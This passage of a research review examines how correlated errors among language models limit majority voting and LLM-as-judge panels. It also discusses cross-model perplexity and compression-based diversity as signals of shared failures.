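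In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, the dataset used in the BERT experiments, and the correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average error correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, even after allowing for some pairs being harder than others.

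All nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and that label was right for 90.9% of them. On the other 681 pairs, where the models disagreed, the majority label was right only 63% of the time. But the nine models were all wrong on 51 pairs, and Kohli's figures imply that they all gave the same wrong label on 29 of these. If each model had picked one of the two wrong labels at random, all nine would have matched on fewer than 1 in 250 such pairs. Some of these cases may be sentences that people also read in two ways, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators disagreed.

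On the Colombian law questions, the majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the models had the same average accuracy but made independent errors, their vote would have been right about 98% of the time. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. For someone without the labelled questions needed to find that out, the vote would have been a reasonable choice, because it was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and about 10 points above their average.

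Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer them even though no vote recovers the right answers. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% is not evidence of collective knowledge. Some of the questions that nearly all the models failed were also unfair. Several referred to a document the models did not have, and one contained an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

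### Accurate judges from different companies

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested a panel of more capable judges from competing companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each judge had to pick the better response in 400 pairs from RewardBench, where the preferred response is known. With only two options, two judges that are both wrong always agree, so the useful measure is how often they are wrong together.

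The three judges had an average accuracy of 92%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five smaller open-weight models were 66% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.20. The three strong judges were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes by the formula above, while the five weak ones were equivalent to 2.8.

Errors in the reference labels could explain part of this difference, because accurate judges will all seem wrong wherever the label is wrong. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and each judge makes real mistakes on 3% of the pairs, independently of the others. Each judge's measured accuracy would then be 92%, and the correlation between two judges' measured errors would be 0.59. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping 1 to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among ten open-weight judges,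 but those judges made so many real mistakes that a few wrong labels had little effect.

Wrong labels probably don't explain everything. If the same 5% of labels were wrong, the strong judges' errors should also correlate at about 0.13 with the open-weight models' errors. But Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.07 between the open-weight models and a larger group of strong judges, which included three Gemini models.

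Whether the majority vote was more accurate than the average judge depended on the task. On RewardBench, the three judges' majority was right on 93.3% of the pairs, slightly more than their average of 92%. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe responses, the majority was right on 68.0%, less than the average judge's 71%. Adding three Gemini models and the five open-weight models to the panel raised the effective number of votes on RewardBench from 1.4 to 3.8 but lowered the vote's accuracy to 91.5%, so adding weaker models can make a panel less accurate even when it makes the panel more diverse.

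### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement is useful even when agreement proves little, because two models that give different answers cannot both be right. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, turn this into a score that needs no labels. One model answers, and a second model reads the answer without writing its own. The score, cross-model perplexity, measures how surprising the second model finds the answer:

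CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the probability that the second model assigns to token t, given the question and the earlier tokens. For a one-token answer, CMP is 1.25 if the second model gives it a probability of 80%, and 50 if it gives it 2%.

Gorbett and Jana compared CMP with the first model's own uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its next-token probabilities. They used seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5.

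| Questions | Second model's surprise | First model's own uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| TriviaQA (trivia without a supporting text) | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The second model helped most on MMLU, where the first model was often wrong but confident, and not at all on trivia questions without supporting text. When Qwen 7B checked Mistral 7B's answers on TriviaQA, CMP had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own uncertainty. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to knowledge gaps shared by the two models.

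In every pair they tested, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so the benefit could come from having a better model check a worse one. But on MMLU, CMP worked about equally well whether the gap in accuracy was large or small. Having the second model write its own answer and checking whether the two answers matched worked even better, with an AUROC of 0.90 on GSM8K, but it requires more computation.

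Any such check misses shared errors, because the models don't disagree on them. In the earlier example with two options and models that are 80% accurate, flagging every question on which two models disagree would catch 80% of the first model's errors if the errors were independent. If both models were wrong on the same 11.2% of questions, it would catch only 44%, and the answers they agree on would be right 86% of the time instead of 94%.

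### Do similar models share more errors?

None of these studies tests whether models with more similar representations choose the same wrong answers more often. Kim and colleagues mention similar representations only as a possible explanation for their results. Gorbett and Jana suggest that representation similarity could help choose a second model, but leave this to future work. Usama and Chang found higher CKA on problems that both models failed, but CKA was also higher when the two models gave different answers. Their results therefore do not suggest that similar representations produce the same mistakes.

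The closest evidence comes from the text that models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They measured how different two models' responses are by compressing them. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance is

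NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Two texts that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 180 bytes together have a distance of (180 − 100)/120 = 0.67. The more patterns the texts share, the shorter the joint file and the smaller the distance. Because the distance also depends on which characters a model uses, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each response, measured the distance again, and removed the part of the original distance that could be predicted from the shuffled one.

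They then had the same models answer questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair of models, they took all pairings of answers in which at least one was wrong, and counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer. They compared this share with the level expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

The expected share depends on how often each of the two models is wrong and on how often the other 36 models choose the same wrong answer to each question. The measure therefore accounts for wrong answers that many models choose, unlike the chance levels used by Kim and colleagues and by Ding. It does not fully account for some questions being harder than others for every model, which also makes models fail together.

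Models whose responses differed more in their patterns shared fewer errors. After controlling for accuracy and similarity in meaning, the rank correlation averaged −0.22 and was negative on all ten benchmarks. κ was 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 for the most different. This result depends on the correction for shuffled text, because the relationship had the opposite sign without it. Differences in meaning alone did not predict shared errors once Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy.

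A correlation of −0.22 is too weak to identify which models will fail together, and compressed text does not measure internal activations. Researchers could test representations directly with the open models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, whose answers Kim and colleagues have already compared. They would need to use a similarity score corrected for width and sample size, and to control for accuracy, shared architecture and tempting wrong answers. To learn about distribution shift, they would also need to compare familiar with unfamiliar questions, which none of these studies of shared errors did.
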